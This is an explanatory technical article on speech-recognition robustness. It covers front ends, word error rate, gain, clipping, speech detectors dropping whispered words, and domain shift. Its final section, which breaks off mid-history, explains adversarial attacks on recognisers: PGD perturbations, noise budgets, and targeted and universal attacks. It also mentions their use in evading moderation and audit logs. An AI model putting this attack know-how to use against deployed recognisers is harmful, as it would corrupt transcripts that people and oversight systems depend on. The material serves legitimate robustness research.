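# Robustness of speech recognition to volume perturbation, adversarial noise and domain shift, and its cost in clean accuracy

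## What do volume perturbation, domain shift and clean accuracy mean for a speech recogniser?

In automatic speech recognition (ASR), a computer program converts recorded speech into text. Dictation software, captioning services and voice assistants depend on it. Current systems make few errors on most standard test recordings. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares 86 systems, and in its figures of 27 March 2026 the best has an average error rate of 5.42% over eight English test sets.

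Robustness is the degree to which a speech recogniser stays accurate when its input changes. The recording may be louder or quieter than the training recordings. It may contain added noise, either natural or designed to make the system fail. Or the speech may come from a setting that the training data did not cover, such as a meeting when the system was trained on audiobooks. Engineers have remedies for all of these, most of them changes to training, but a remedy can make the recogniser less accurate on clean speech that it handled well before.

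### From waveform to transcript

A microphone turns air pressure into a voltage, and a converter measures that voltage at fixed intervals. Each measurement is called a sample. Speech recognisers commonly work with 16,000 samples per second, so a ten-second recording is a list of 160,000 numbers.

Many recognisers first convert these numbers into a log-mel spectrogram, a table of how much energy the sound has in each frequency band at each moment. Whisper, OpenAI's family of recognisers, is typical. In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) cut the audio into 25-millisecond windows, one starting every 10 milliseconds, and compute the logarithm of the energy in 80 bands for each window. The bands follow the mel scale, which spaces frequencies roughly as human hearing does, so they are narrow for low sounds and wide for high ones. One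 second of speech becomes about 100 columns, or frames, of 80 numbers each.

The alternative is a learned front end. Models such as wav2vec 2.0 take the raw samples and learn their own features from large amounts of untranscribed speech. They then need fine-tuning, a further round of training on transcribed speech, before they can produce text.

In both cases the next part is an encoder, a neural network that turns the input into a shorter sequence of vectors. Whisper's encoder produces one vector for every 20 milliseconds of audio. A transcript has far fewer labels (characters or pieces of words) than the recording has vectors, and the training data do not show which vector belongs to which label. *End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues, 2023) classifies recognisers by how they deal with this missing alignment. Three designs are common.

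Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) outputs one label per vector, and one of the possible labels is a special blank. The software merges repeated labels and then deletes the blanks, so the ten outputs s, –, –, e, e, –, e, e, –, – give "see", where – is the blank. CTC treats the outputs as independent of each other given the audio, so, in the words of *End-to-End Attention-based Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (2015), a CTC network "lacks a language model".

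A transducer adds a second network that takes in the labels produced so far, so each new label depends on both the audio and the preceding text. At each vector, the transducer can output any number of labels, including none, and then outputs a blank to move to the next vector.

An attention-based encoder-decoder produces the transcript one label at a time until it outputs an end-of-sentence symbol. Before each label, it computes a weight for every encoder vector and takes the weighted average, so it can use information from any part of the recording.

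All three assign a probability to a transcript given the audio. For CTC it is a sum over every alignment A that reduces to the transcript C:

P(C | X) = Σ_A Π_t P(a_t | h_t)

Here X is the input, h_t is the encoder's vector at step t and a_t is the label at that step. Training lowers the loss, which is the negative logarithm of this probability for the correct transcript. An attacker can instead look for a disturbance that raises the loss.

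A recogniser's design affects its robustness. Prabhavalkar and colleagues cite a finding that attention-based models do badly on long or noisy recordings because nothing forces their alignment to run from left to right. They also cite a relative reduction of 5 to 14% in error rate from training with CTC and attention together. All three designs remain in use. Among the open models on the leaderboard, Srivastav and colleagues count 32 with a transformer decoder (the usual form of encoder-decoder today), 26 with CTC and 8 with a transducer. Another 12 are encoder-decoders that use a large language model, already trained on large amounts of text, as the decoder. These counts include some hybrids twice.

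### Word error rate

The standard measure of accuracy is the word error rate (WER). It compares the system's output with a reference transcript and counts the smallest number of word changes that separate the two:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and N is the number of words in the reference. If the speaker says "turn the volume down in the kitchen" and the system returns "turn a volume down the kitchen now", it has substituted "a" for "the", deleted "in" and inserted "now". Three errors in seven reference words give a WER of 42.9%.

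Insertions have no upper limit, so WER can exceed 100%. If the speaker says "stop" and the system returns "please stop it now", the WER is 300%.

WER also counts differences that a human reader would ignore, such as "0" for "zero" or a missing comma, so researchers normalise both texts first. Radford and colleagues found that their normaliser cut WER by up to 50% on several datasets, usually because of a quirk in the reference transcripts, and they warn that a normaliser developed around Whisper's mistakes may favour Whisper. The leaderboard uses a very similar procedure, which removes punctuation, capitals and filler words. WER figures from papers that normalise differently are not strictly comparable, and a gap of a point or two may have nothing to do with the recogniser.

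### Decibels, gain and signal-to-noise ratio

The decibel (dB) expresses a ratio on a logarithmic scale. A tenfold ratio of power is 10 dB.

Gain is the factor g by which software multiplies every sample. Power grows with the square of the sample values, so the gain in decibels is 20 log10 g. Doubling every sample is a gain of about +6 dB.

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the power of the speech relative to the power of any noise or other disturbance in the recording. At an SNR of 20 dB, the speech has 100 times the power of the noise. Turning up a noisy recording amplifies the speech and the noise equally, so it changes the gain but not the SNR.

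### Volume perturbation and domain shift

The phrase "volume perturbation" has two meanings in the literature, and they correspond roughly to gain and to SNR.

In speech toolkits and training recipes, volume perturbation means randomly scaling the loudness of recordings. Peddinti, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *JHU ASPIRE System*, multiplied each training recording by a random factor between 1/64 and 8 (−36 to +18 dB). They did this because well-curated speech collections vary little in loudness, so a network trained on them has little chance to learn to compensate for such variation. Later recipes use a narrower range. *Multilingual Graphemic Hybrid ASR with Massive Data Augmentation* (2019) and *Data Augmentation For Children's Speech Recognition* (2020) both use factors between 0.125 and 2 (−18 to +6 dB), which is also the default range in Lhotse, a software library for preparing speech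 data.

These ranges extend further down than up in decibels, but the recipes that draw the factor uniformly seldom make a recording much quieter. With a range of 0.125 to 2, only one draw in fifteen lowers the level by more than 12 dB. With 1/64 to 8, about seven draws in eight make the recording louder. PaddlePaddle's *Source code for paddlespeech.s2t.frontend.augmentor.volume_perturb* (2021) instead draws the gain uniformly in decibels, which produces quiet versions more often. The amount of quiet speech in training may therefore differ considerably between two systems "trained with volume perturbation".

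*Robust Automatic Speech Recognition via WavAugment Guided Phoneme Adversarial Training* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses the other meaning. It proposes a training method, WAPAT, intended to keep a recogniser's performance on clean samples while making it work under "small volume perturbations and large domain shifts". Its examples of volume perturbation are environmental noise, reverberation and background speakers, and none of the five distortions used in training is a change of loudness. The paper also lists "volume perturbation" next to speed perturbation as an older training technique, apparently in the toolkit sense. It does not report a test of loudness, although a literal reading of the abstract would suggest one.

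From here on, *gain change* means multiplying every sample by one constant, and *small perturbation* means a low-level signal added to the recording, whether natural or crafted. Reverberation fits the second term loosely. An echo is a delayed and altered copy of the speech added to the original, but in a large room it is not always faint.

Domain shift is a difference between training and test speech in acoustics, speakers, speaking style, vocabulary or transcription convention. Several of these can change at once, as they do between two common datasets. LibriSpeech is read speech from audiobooks, with no punctuation or capitals in its transcripts, while the AMI corpus is spontaneous speech from meetings, with hesitations and repetitions kept in the transcripts. One model that Qi and colleagues fine-tuned on 100 hours of LibriSpeech had a WER of 3.32% on LibriSpeech's cleaner test set and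 45.02% on AMI.

The effect of domain shift is harder to measure than the effect of a perturbation. A tester can add noise to a recording and compare the same words from the same speaker with and without it. AMI meetings have no matching audiobook recordings, so the gap of about 42 points reflects both the unfamiliar speech and the greater difficulty of transcribing meetings for any system, including one trained on them.

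### Average-case and worst-case robustness

A recogniser has good average-case robustness if its WER stays low over disturbances that arise independently of the model, such as traffic noise, a gain change or a new accent. The tester samples these disturbances and averages the WER. Worst-case robustness is how well the recogniser withstands an adversary who studies the model before choosing the disturbance. To measure it, the tester fixes a perturbation budget, such as a minimum SNR, and searches within it for the added signal that raises WER the most.

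*Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) tested the same models on non-adversarial disturbances and on adversarial attacks, and the two rankings differ sharply. Of the nine English models in its main comparison, Whisper large came first on non-adversarial disturbances and wav2vec 2.0 large came last. Under attacks computed separately for each recording, wav2vec 2.0 large came first and Whisper large fourth, while a transducer from Nvidia's Parakeet family fell from second to seventh. Only the ranks can be compared, because the non-adversarial scores are adjusted for how badly each disturbance degrades the sound and the adversarial scores are not. Even wav2vec 2.0 large did poorly under attack, with its WER rising by 31 points.

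Adversarial noise does more damage than random noise partly because of geometry. A ten-second recording sampled at 16 kHz is a point in a space of 160,000 dimensions, and the model's loss rises steeply in some directions but hardly at all in most. Random noise spreads its energy over all of them, while an attacker who can compute the gradient, the direction of steepest increase, can put all the energy in that direction. To a first approximation, noise along the gradient changes the loss by √160,000, or 400, times as much as typical random noise of equal power. A test with thousands of random noises can therefore miss a failure that an attacker finds in a few steps.

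Robustness to adversarial noise also doesn't guarantee robustness to ordinary disturbances, because these are often much larger than the attacker's budget. A model that withstood every disturbance within some budget would withstand random noise within that budget too. But doubling the amplitude of a recording is the same as adding the recording to itself, which counts as a disturbance at an SNR of 0 dB. The attacks of Shah and colleagues range from 40 dB down to 10 dB, so a model that resisted all of them could still fail on a gain change that a listener would barely find annoying. A new accent or unfamiliar vocabulary is even further outside the budget.

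### Clean accuracy

Clean WER is the WER on undisturbed recordings of the kind the model was trained or fine-tuned on. For a model fine-tuned on LibriSpeech, the natural test set is LibriSpeech's own. Benchmarks that compare many models use "clean" more loosely, to mean any good recording before the tester disturbs it. No single test set represents the training data of a model like Whisper, which was trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet.

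A change to the model or its training involves a trade-off when it lowers WER on disturbed speech but raises it on clean speech. For example, a change might lower a recogniser's WER in noise by eight points, from 20% to 12%, and raise its clean WER by one point, from 5% to 6%.

Many papers report WER degradation, which is the WER on disturbed speech minus the WER on the clean speech it is compared with. A model can have a smaller degradation because its clean WER is higher. For example, a model with 5% WER on clean speech and 20% in noise has a degradation of 15 points. A model with 10% and 22% has a degradation of only 12 points, although it is worse on both kinds of speech.

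## Why can a change of loudness alter a transcript, and how much does it?

A gain change does not alter the words, pitch or SNR of a recording, and over a wide range listeners understand the speech equally well. A recogniser may still return a different transcript, because the input to its neural network often depends on the recording's level, and the training data may have contained little speech at that level. Many systems remove this dependence before the network, so a pure gain change has no effect on them. In published tests, the larger losses come from the processing around the network, when peaks clip or a speech detector discards quiet speech before it reaches the recogniser.

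### The effect of gain on a log-mel spectrogram

Write x[n] for the samples of a recording and g·x[n] for the samples after a gain of g. The front end takes a Fourier transform of each short window, which splits the sound into frequencies. The transform is linear, so its output also grows by the factor g, and the power at each frequency, a squared magnitude, grows by g². A mel band is a sum of these powers with fixed weights. Its energy E(t, f), at time t in band f, therefore becomes g²E(t, f), and the logarithm turns the factor into a sum:

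log10(g² E(t, f)) = log10 E(t, f) + 2 log10 g

The second term does not depend on t or f, so a gain change shifts the whole log-mel spectrogram by one constant and leaves the pattern of the speech intact. Doubling the amplitude adds 0.60 to every value, and a 20 dB attenuation (g = 0.1) subtracts 2.

A neural network does not automatically cancel such a constant. Its first layer computes weighted sums of the features, and a shift of c changes each sum by c times the total of its weights. Training can push those totals towards zero or adjust later layers to compensate, but only if the training recordings vary in level.

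### Whisper's front end, step by step

Whisper is an example of a front end that keeps the shift. A copy of its code on Hugging Face takes the mel energies through four steps:

1. Raise any energy below 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻¹⁰, and take the base-10 logarithm.
2. Find the largest value in the whole spectrogram, and raise every value more than 8 below it to exactly 8 below it.
3. Add 4.
4. Divide by 4.

Eight units of log energy equal 80 dB, so Mintlify's *log mel spectrogram*, an online guide to the function, describes the second step as limiting the dynamic range, the difference between the loudest and quietest values, to 80 dB. After the division by 4, the features span at most 2 units.

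Now multiply the recording by g. The logarithm adds 2 log10 g to every value. The largest value moves by the same amount and takes the floor with it, so the second step does not remove the shift. The third and fourth steps use fixed numbers, which leaves

shift = (2 log10 g) / 4 = ½ log10 g

An attenuation of 20 dB lowers every feature by 0.5, a quarter of the full range. Even the features for digital silence shift, because although multiplying zero by g leaves it at zero, the second step places silence 8 below the loudest value, which falls with the attenuation.

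This holds until the recording is so quiet that the moving floor drops below the fixed limit of 10⁻¹⁰. The table uses an invented recording whose largest mel energy is 10.

| Gain | Largest feature | Smallest possible feature | Width of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| +20 dB, without clipping | 1.75 | −0.25 | 2.00 |
| 0 dB | 1.25 | −0.75 | 2.00 |
| −20 dB | 0.75 | −1.25 | 2.00 |
| −40 dB | 0.25 | −1.50 | 1.75 |
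| −60 dB | −0.25 | −1.50 | 1.25 |

For this recording, the range starts to shrink at −30 dB. At −40 dB, everything more than 70 dB below the loudest sound gets the same value, and at −60 dB everything more than 50 dB below it does. Background noise usually covers the bottom of the range, so at −40 dB the shift of 1.0 probably matters more than the lost detail.

### Cancelling the shift

Subtracting a mean removes the constant. Let L(t, f) be the log-mel value and m(f) its average over the utterance in band f. After a gain change both are larger by c = 2 log10 g, and

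(L(t, f) + c) − (m(f) + c) = L(t, f) − m(f)

Speech engineers have long used this method, which they call cepstral mean normalisation, or CMN (the cepstrum is a further transform of the log spectrum). Besides gain, it removes the effect of a microphone that is more sensitive to some frequencies than others. Such a microphone adds a different constant to each band, and subtracting each band's mean cancels it.

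Models that take raw samples can do the equivalent on the waveform. The usual preparation for wav2vec 2.0 subtracts the mean μ of the recording and divides by its standard deviation σ. A gain of g multiplies all three quantities:

(g·x[n] − gμ) / (gσ) = (x[n] − μ) / σ

Implementations typically add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, which matters only for extremely quiet recordings. For all other recordings, the network receives the same input at any gain and returns the same transcript.

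Normalisation introduces a smaller problem, because the statistics depend on the whole recording. Appending five seconds of silence to five seconds of speech halves the variance, so the speech enters the network 3 dB louder. Dividing by the largest sample instead of the standard deviation would also cancel the gain, but then a single click could determine how loud the speech is. One constant per recording also cannot correct differences in loudness within it, such as those between a person sitting next to the microphone in a meeting and another across the room.

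### Live transcription

A streaming recogniser outputs words while the person is still speaking, so it cannot compute a mean over the whole utterance. It could subtract a fixed mean taken from the training data, but that subtracts the same number from every recording, so it does not remove the gain.

The alternative is a running estimate of the mean. PyTorch's audio library, torchaudio, includes a version of CMN that by default averages over the last 600 frames, or six seconds at the usual 100 frames per second. Its minimum window at the start is 100 frames, so normalisation can't begin until the first second of speech has arrived.

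A running mean also lags behind changes in loudness. Suppose the speech becomes 20 dB quieter, which lowers the log-mel values by 2. One second later, only 100 of the 600 frames in the window are at the new level, so the mean has moved by a sixth of the drop and the features are still about 17 dB too low. A shorter window adapts faster, but its mean starts to follow the speech itself. A long vowel then raises the mean, and subtracting that mean removes part of the vowel.

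Per-channel energy normalisation (PCEN), which Wang and colleagues introduced in *Trainable Frontend For Robust and Far-Field Keyword Spotting* (2016), is a front end that adapts continuously and replaces the logarithm altogether. It first keeps a smoothed energy M for each mel band:

M(t, f) = (1 − s) M(t − 1, f) + s E(t, f)

It then divides the current energy by the smoothed energy and compresses the result:

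PCEN(t, f) = ( E(t, f) / (ε + M(t, f))^α + δ )^r − δ^r

The constant s sets how quickly M adapts. With s = 0.025, M averages over roughly the last 40 frames, or 0.4 seconds. The small number ε prevents division by zero. The exponent r, typically 0.5, compresses large values much as the logarithm does, and δ limits how much very small values vary. The exponent α determines how much of the gain the division removes.

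Once M has settled, a gain of g multiplies both E and M by g², so the ratio changes by a factor of g^(2(1 − α)). The gain cancels completely when α = 1, and with α = 0.98, a common choice, a 20 dB attenuation lowers the ratio by only 0.4 dB. The method works in a live system because M uses only past and present frames. Every step is also differentiable, so training can adjust the constants together with the network.

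The division also weakens any sound that stays constant in a band. This suppresses steady background noise, but a fast smoother also weakens held vowels. Wang and colleagues designed PCEN for keyword spotting, the detection of a short phrase such as the one that activates a voice assistant. Its success on that task does not show how much it would lower the WER of a full recogniser.

### Random gain in training

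Peddinti and colleagues instead applied random gain during training in their recipe for the Kaldi speech toolkit. This leaves the level in the features, so the model has to learn to compensate for it.

Under Whisper's formula, volume perturbation with the now common factors of 0.125 to 2 would shift the features by between −0.45 and +0.15. The range used by Peddinti and colleagues, 1/64 to 8, would shift them by between −0.90 and +0.45. Attenuating a recording by 20 dB shifts them by −0.5, which is outside the first range and inside the second, though uniformly drawn factors would seldom produce a shift close to that.

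If a recogniser normalises each recording, the normalisation removes any random gain applied in training. The gain then has an effect only if it causes clipping, in which case the network trains on clipped speech. Changing the gain of the speech before adding noise at a fixed level varies the SNR, whereas changing it after adding the noise varies only the loudness.

Developers can also train on recordings that already differ in loudness. According to Shah and colleagues, Whisper was trained with only one augmentation, SpecAugment, which blanks out random blocks of the spectrogram. Any tolerance Whisper has for gain changes must then come mostly from the variety of its training audio.

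In principle, normalisation should reduce clean accuracy less than random gain does. It discards the absolute level, which carries little information about the words spoken, while random gain makes the network use part of its capacity to map many inputs to the same words. Measuring how much random gain reduces clean accuracy would require training the same model with and without it and comparing clean WER, which none of the tests below does.

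### Losses that normalisation cannot undo

Normalisation can reverse a multiplication only if the multiplied samples stay within the range that digital audio can store. Software usually scales the largest value in this range to 1. When a gain pushes a sample above 1, the software stores 1 instead, which flattens the peak. Different peaks can end up with the same flat top, so no later step can recover the originals.

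Clipping also adds frequencies that the sound did not contain. For example, a pure 500 Hz tone with an amplitude of 0.5 would reach 2 when amplified by a factor of four. If the limit is 1, the tone spends two thirds of each cycle at the limit and gains a component at 1,500 Hz that is only 13 dB weaker than the tone itself. In speech, components like this fall in the frequency range that distinguishes vowels. Turning the recording down afterwards makes the speech and the distortion quieter by the same amount.

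Very quiet recordings lose information through rounding. The common 16-bit format stores each sample as a whole number between −32,768 and 32,767. Suppose a recording has a root-mean-square (RMS) amplitude, a kind of average size, of 0.05, or about 1,640 of these steps. A faint consonant such as "f" might be 30 dB weaker, or 52 steps. Turning the recording down by 40 dB and saving it reduces the RMS amplitude of the speech as a whole to 16 steps and that of the consonant to about half a step, so nearly all of the consonant's samples are rounded to −1, 0 or 1. Turning the file back up by 40 dB changes these values to −100, 0 or 100.

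Rounding error behaves roughly like noise with an RMS amplitude of 0.29 steps. In this example, the SNR falls from 75 dB to 35 dB for the speech as a whole, which is harmless, but it falls to about 5 dB for the consonant. Software that keeps samples as floating-point numbers avoids this loss, because the rounding error shrinks in proportion to the sample. A gain test run entirely in floating point therefore omits some of the effect of a badly set recording level on real files.

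A voice activity detector (VAD), which decides which parts of the audio contain speech, can remove whole words. Applications use a VAD to save computation, to determine when a person has finished speaking, and to keep the recogniser from producing text during silence. If the VAD discards a segment, the recogniser never receives it, so normalisation in the recogniser's front end cannot restore it.

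The simplest speech detectors compare the signal's energy with a threshold, so lowering the gain alone can push speech below it. Torchaudio's own detector relies on a simple power measurement, and PyTorch notes that users may need to adjust its trigger level to the level of the signal. Neural detectors learn the decision from examples, so their tolerance for quiet speech depends on their training data, as a recogniser's does.

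### Quiet recordings and quiet talkers

Speaking softly or far from the microphone also makes a recording quiet, but unlike a gain change, it lowers the SNR. In open space, the speech that reaches the microphone directly drops by 6 dB with each doubling of the distance, so moving from half a metre to four metres lowers the SNR by 18 dB if the noise stays the same. Automatic gain control in the device can restore the loudness but not the SNR.

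Speakers differ considerably in loudness even on the same device. In *Moonshine*, a paper on a family of small recognisers for live transcription, Jeffries, King and colleagues (2024) measured the noise of a tablet's fan during user studies of an application. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) was between 9 and 17 dB, depending on the speaker. Adversarial noise of a fixed amplitude is likewise stronger relative to the speech in a quiet recording.

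Distance also makes a room's echoes stronger relative to the direct sound, and turning up the volume does not undo this. In *RIR-Mega-Speech*, Goswami (2026) added simulated room echoes to LibriSpeech recordings and transcribed 1,500 of them with Whisper small. WER was 5.20% without the echoes and 7.70% with them. It rose from about 6% in rooms where echoes die away within 0.2 to 0.4 seconds to about 10% in rooms where they last 1.0 to 1.2 seconds, and it fell as the direct sound became stronger.

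The vocal folds do not vibrate in a whisper, so it also lacks the pitch and regular harmonics of normal speech, and amplifying it to normal loudness does not add them. A test on whispers therefore combines a low level, usually a lower SNR, and a different kind of sound, and cannot measure the effect of gain alone.

### Tests with artificial gain

Jeffries and colleagues noticed during development that Whisper's accuracy varies with input level. To test the effect of gain alone, they applied a range of gains to LibriSpeech's cleaner test set and compared their Moonshine Base with a Whisper model of similar size. Moonshine had the lower WER over most of the range, but its WER rose above Whisper's below −40 dB.

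The crossover reflects relative robustness more than absolute robustness. At the original level, Moonshine Base has a WER of 3.23% on this test set, about one point lower than Whisper base.en's 4.25%. The curves therefore cross roughly where attenuation has raised Moonshine's WER by one point more than Whisper's. An attenuation of 40 dB divides every sample by 100, which a well-designed product should avoid. Jeffries and colleagues conclude that Moonshine Base is robust to varying input levels where designers can prevent such extremes.

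The front ends may explain part of the difference at low volume. Moonshine takes raw samples, which shrink to a hundredth of their normal size at −40 dB, while the logarithm in Whisper's front end turns the same attenuation into a shift of 1.0. But the two models also differ in architecture and training data, and the sweep does not separate these causes.

In Speech Robust Bench, Shah and colleagues tested amplification but not attenuation, using torchaudio's Vol function to apply gains of 10, 20, 30 and 40 (+20 to +32 dB). According to PyTorch's published source code, this function multiplies the waveform by the gain and then limits every sample to the range from −1 to 1. A gain of 10 therefore clips any sample above a tenth of full scale, and a gain of 40 clips any above a fortieth.

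The share of samples that clip depends on the recording's original level. If a recording has an RMS amplitude of 0.05 and its samples follow a Laplace distribution, a common approximation for speech, a gain of 10 clips about 6% of the samples and a gain of 40 clips about half. At the highest gains, the test therefore mainly measures robustness to clipping.

Shah and colleagues' estimates of sound quality agree with this. They used two programs that predict how listeners would rate a recording, and rescaled the results so that the average is 50 and higher scores mean more damage. A gain of 10 scores 50.0 and a gain of 40 scores 80.7, slightly worse than the 78.0 for a filter that removes everything above 500 Hz. Loudness alone cannot explain the damage, because one of the programs, PESQ, matches the levels of the clean and altered recordings before comparing them, and its score still worsens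 with each increase in gain, from 61.3 to 81.6.

The benchmark's summary scores combine gain with resampling, low-pass filtering and high-pass filtering in one audio-processing category, so they don't isolate the effect of gain either. On LibriSpeech, the WER degradation in this category, adjusted for sound quality, is 6.9 for Whisper large and 63.6 for Whisper base. For environmental noise, the figures are 2.0 and 6.6. Both models use the same front end, so Whisper base evidently degrades much more under at least one of the four operations, which may or may not be gain.

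Goswami instead removed differences in loudness. He scaled 500 of the recordings with simulated echoes to the same RMS level, −20 dB relative to full scale, and Whisper small had a WER of 8.00% on them. The WER without scaling was 7.70%, but it was measured on all 1,500 recordings, so the difference of 0.3 points may come from the choice of recordings. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, at 6.57 to 9.58% for the 500 recordings and 7.04 to 8.35% for the 1,500.

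Goswami concludes that loudness variation is not a major factor in this corpus. That is reasonable, but the experiment is a weak test of Whisper's tolerance to loudness changes, because an interval three points wide would hide a modest effect and no large gain changes were imposed. The next step in the experiment was more informative. Goswami added white noise to the loudness-normalised recordings at an SNR between 10 and 15 dB, and the drop in SNR nearly quadrupled the WER, to 30.95%.

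### Whispered speech behind a speech detector

*Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger losses. In this study of dictation, researchers employed by a company that makes dictation software streamed recordings to eleven systems in real time. One set of recordings came from EARS, a public collection in which 107 speakers read the same passage normally and in a whisper.

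A copy of Whisper Large V3 that Mansoor and colleagues ran themselves had a WER of 1.5% on the normal readings and 11.5% on the whispered ones. A second copy, with a VAD in front of it, had 1.0% and 42.9%. The copies also cut the audio into segments differently, so the gap between their WERs on whispers is not the effect of the VAD alone. Switching off the VAD in the second copy lowered its WER on whispers by 10.1 points, about a third of the gap.

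They also compared three configurations of the first copy. In the normal one, a detector called Silero only chooses where to cut the audio, and Whisper receives all of it. In the other two, either Silero or a second detector, TEN, also discards what it classifies as silence. The table gives the WER for each configuration and the number of recordings without speech, out of ten, for which Whisper produced text. The first two columns are from dictations by one speaker, 73 in the quiet room and 16 whispered, and are scored more strictly than the EARS column.

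| Treatment of the audio | Quiet room | Whispered | Whispered, EARS | Text without speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper receives everything | 8.3% | 10.1% | 11.5% | 6 of 10 |
| Silero discards silence | 8.0% | 51.4% | 38.3% | 0 of 10 |
| TEN discards silence | 7.2% | 10.7% | 14.4% | 2 of 10 |

When Silero discarded audio, the transcripts were missing 44.6% of the words in the one speaker's whispered dictations. The effect varied between people. On EARS, 62 of the 107 speakers had a whispered WER of 20% or more with Silero, compared with 20 when Whisper received all the audio.

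At its default threshold, the TEN detector classified 79% of the short windows in whispered recordings as speech, and the Silero detector 37%. Lowering Silero's threshold to 0.2 helped only a little, and WER on the one speaker's whispered dictations was still 41.1%. These results show that most of the loss occurred before Whisper received the audio. A whisper is quieter than normal speech and also lacks voicing, and the results do not show how much each property contributed to the failure.

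Some current recognisers can transcribe whispers well. Five of the eleven systems, including Gemini and OpenAI's hosted streaming Whisper, lost less than one point between the normal and whispered EARS readings. The passage is well known and may have been in their training data, so the results could be worse on new sentences.

A developer who tested only on clean speech at normal volume would have had good reasons to let Silero discard audio. With Silero, WER in the quiet room was slightly lower, though this may be chance, and Whisper stopped outputting false text during silence. TEN kept nearly all of the whispered words but classified more background talk as speech.

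Adjusting a speech detector can sometimes avoid the trade-off. Mansoor and colleagues' copy of another open model, Qwen3-ASR, left out 32.2% of the words in the one speaker's whispered dictations. After they relaxed the speech detector that runs before it, the model left out only 5.7%. WER on the normally spoken English did not rise, and the model produced no text on silence.

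## How can a barely audible crafted noise break a recogniser?

An attacker with a copy of a recogniser can compute how its loss changes with each audio sample, then adjust the samples to raise the loss. The resulting perturbation can be much quieter than the noise that normally causes errors. At an SNR of 27 dB, where the perturbation sounds like a faint hiss, such attacks have pushed widely used open recognisers past 100% WER.

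### The attack as an optimisation

Let x be the recording, y its correct transcript and L the recogniser's loss. The attacker looks for the perturbation δ that solves

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The limit ε is the perturbation budget, and the norm ‖δ‖ measures the size of δ. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared samples, so bounding it limits the total energy. The max-norm is the largest absolute sample value, so bounding it limits every sample separately.

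The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which in this case climbs the loss despite its name. It starts with a perturbation of zero and repeats three steps:

1. Run the recogniser on x + δ and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every sample.
2. Change δ slightly in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If δ now exceeds the budget, replace it with the nearest perturbation that does not. This is the projection.

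For a max-norm budget, one round is

δ_{k+1} = Π_ε( δ_k + α · sign(∇L(x + δ_k, y)) )

where α is the step size and Π_ε cuts every value of δ back to the range from −ε to ε. For an L2 budget, the projection scales the whole perturbation down instead.

The formula uses only the sign of the gradient because, to a first approximation, the loss rises by the sum of each sample's change times its gradient. If no sample may change by more than ε, this sum is largest when every sample moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. Each sample adds very little, but the effects add up over the whole recording. The approximation is accurate only for small changes, so PGD takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each one.

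These attacks require a white-box attacker, who can compute gradients using the model's weights. A black-box attacker can only submit recordings and read the transcripts, or compute the perturbation on a different model and hope that it transfers.

### Budgets, SNR and loudness

An SNR limit translates directly into an L2 budget. Shah and colleagues use

ε = 10^(−SNR/20) · ‖x‖₂

At 30 dB, the perturbation therefore has 3.2% of the speech's norm.

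| Minimum SNR | Norm of the perturbation relative to the speech | Power relative to the speech |
|---|---|---|
| 40 dB | 1% | 1/10,000 |
| 30 dB | 3.2% | 1/1,000 |
| 27 dB | 4.5% | 1/500 |
| 20 dB | 10% | 1/100 |
| 10 dB | 32% | 1/10 |

Some papers instead fix the budget as an absolute amplitude, which makes the attack's strength depend on how loud the recording is. If each sample can change by at most 0.002, where full scale is 1, and the speech has an RMS amplitude of 0.05, the SNR cannot fall below 28 dB. If the same speech is turned down by 20 dB, to an RMS amplitude of 0.005, the SNR can fall to 8 dB. The attack is then much stronger, although the model and the budget are the same. A model may therefore appear less robust on one corpus than on another only because the recordings are quieter.

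An SNR budget removes this effect because ε scales with the speech. After a gain of g, the attacker can add g·δ instead of δ, which gives g·(x + δ), the original adversarial example at a different volume. The transcript may still change in a model such as Whisper, whose features shift with the gain, but the noise limit stays the same relative to the speech.

Two budgets with the same SNR can still differ in strength. *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) requires an SNR of at least 27 dB but enforces it with a max-norm limit, which caps every sample of the perturbation at 4.5% of the recording's RMS amplitude. An L2 budget of 27 dB permits all of these perturbations and also some with higher peaks, such as one that puts all its energy into a tenth of the recording at about three times that amplitude. Appending as much silence as there is speech leaves the recording's L2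 norm, and so the L2 budget, unchanged, but it halves the mean power and so tightens the max-norm limit by 3 dB.

Attack results from different papers are comparable only if the SNR, the norm and the strength of the search all match. If a paper limits the noise in absolute terms, the reader also needs to know how loud the test recordings were. An average over several SNRs, as in Speech Robust Bench, is not comparable with a result at a single SNR.

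### Targeted, untargeted and universal attacks

The attack described so far is untargeted, meaning that any wrong transcript will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a sentence t and adjusts δ to minimise L(x + δ, t) until the recogniser outputs exactly t. This is harder because only one output counts as success. A recogniser that keeps the correct transcript under every perturbation within the budget also resists targeted attacks, but one that resists targeted attacks may still produce wrong transcripts.

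Researchers disagree about whether targeted or untargeted attacks matter more. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) studied only targeted attacks in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, arguing that untargeted ones often cause little more than spelling errors. Nafez and colleagues argue that making speech unreadable is useful in itself to someone who wants to evade content moderation, keyword search or audit logs. The errors they report, given below, are far worse than misspellings.

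Attacks also differ in how many recordings one perturbation has to work on. A per-recording attack computes a new δ for each recording, so the attacker needs the whole recording in advance. A universal attack computes one perturbation that should work on any speech, so the attacker could add it to live audio.

Shah and colleagues compute universal perturbations by going through a set of development recordings one by one. If the current perturbation does not change enough characters in the model's transcript, the algorithm adjusts it until it does, then reduces it to stay within the size limit. The algorithm goes through the set repeatedly until the perturbation works on a large enough share of the recordings. The researchers then add it to test recordings that the algorithm has not used.

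### Targeted attacks and human listeners

Early attacks on neural recognisers in 2017 were untargeted. In 2018, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed that an attacker could alter a recording slightly so that a recogniser returned any chosen sentence. They used the CTC loss to find the perturbation and a max-norm limit to keep it small. The perturbations were quiet but audible, and the attack failed when the recording was played through a loudspeaker.

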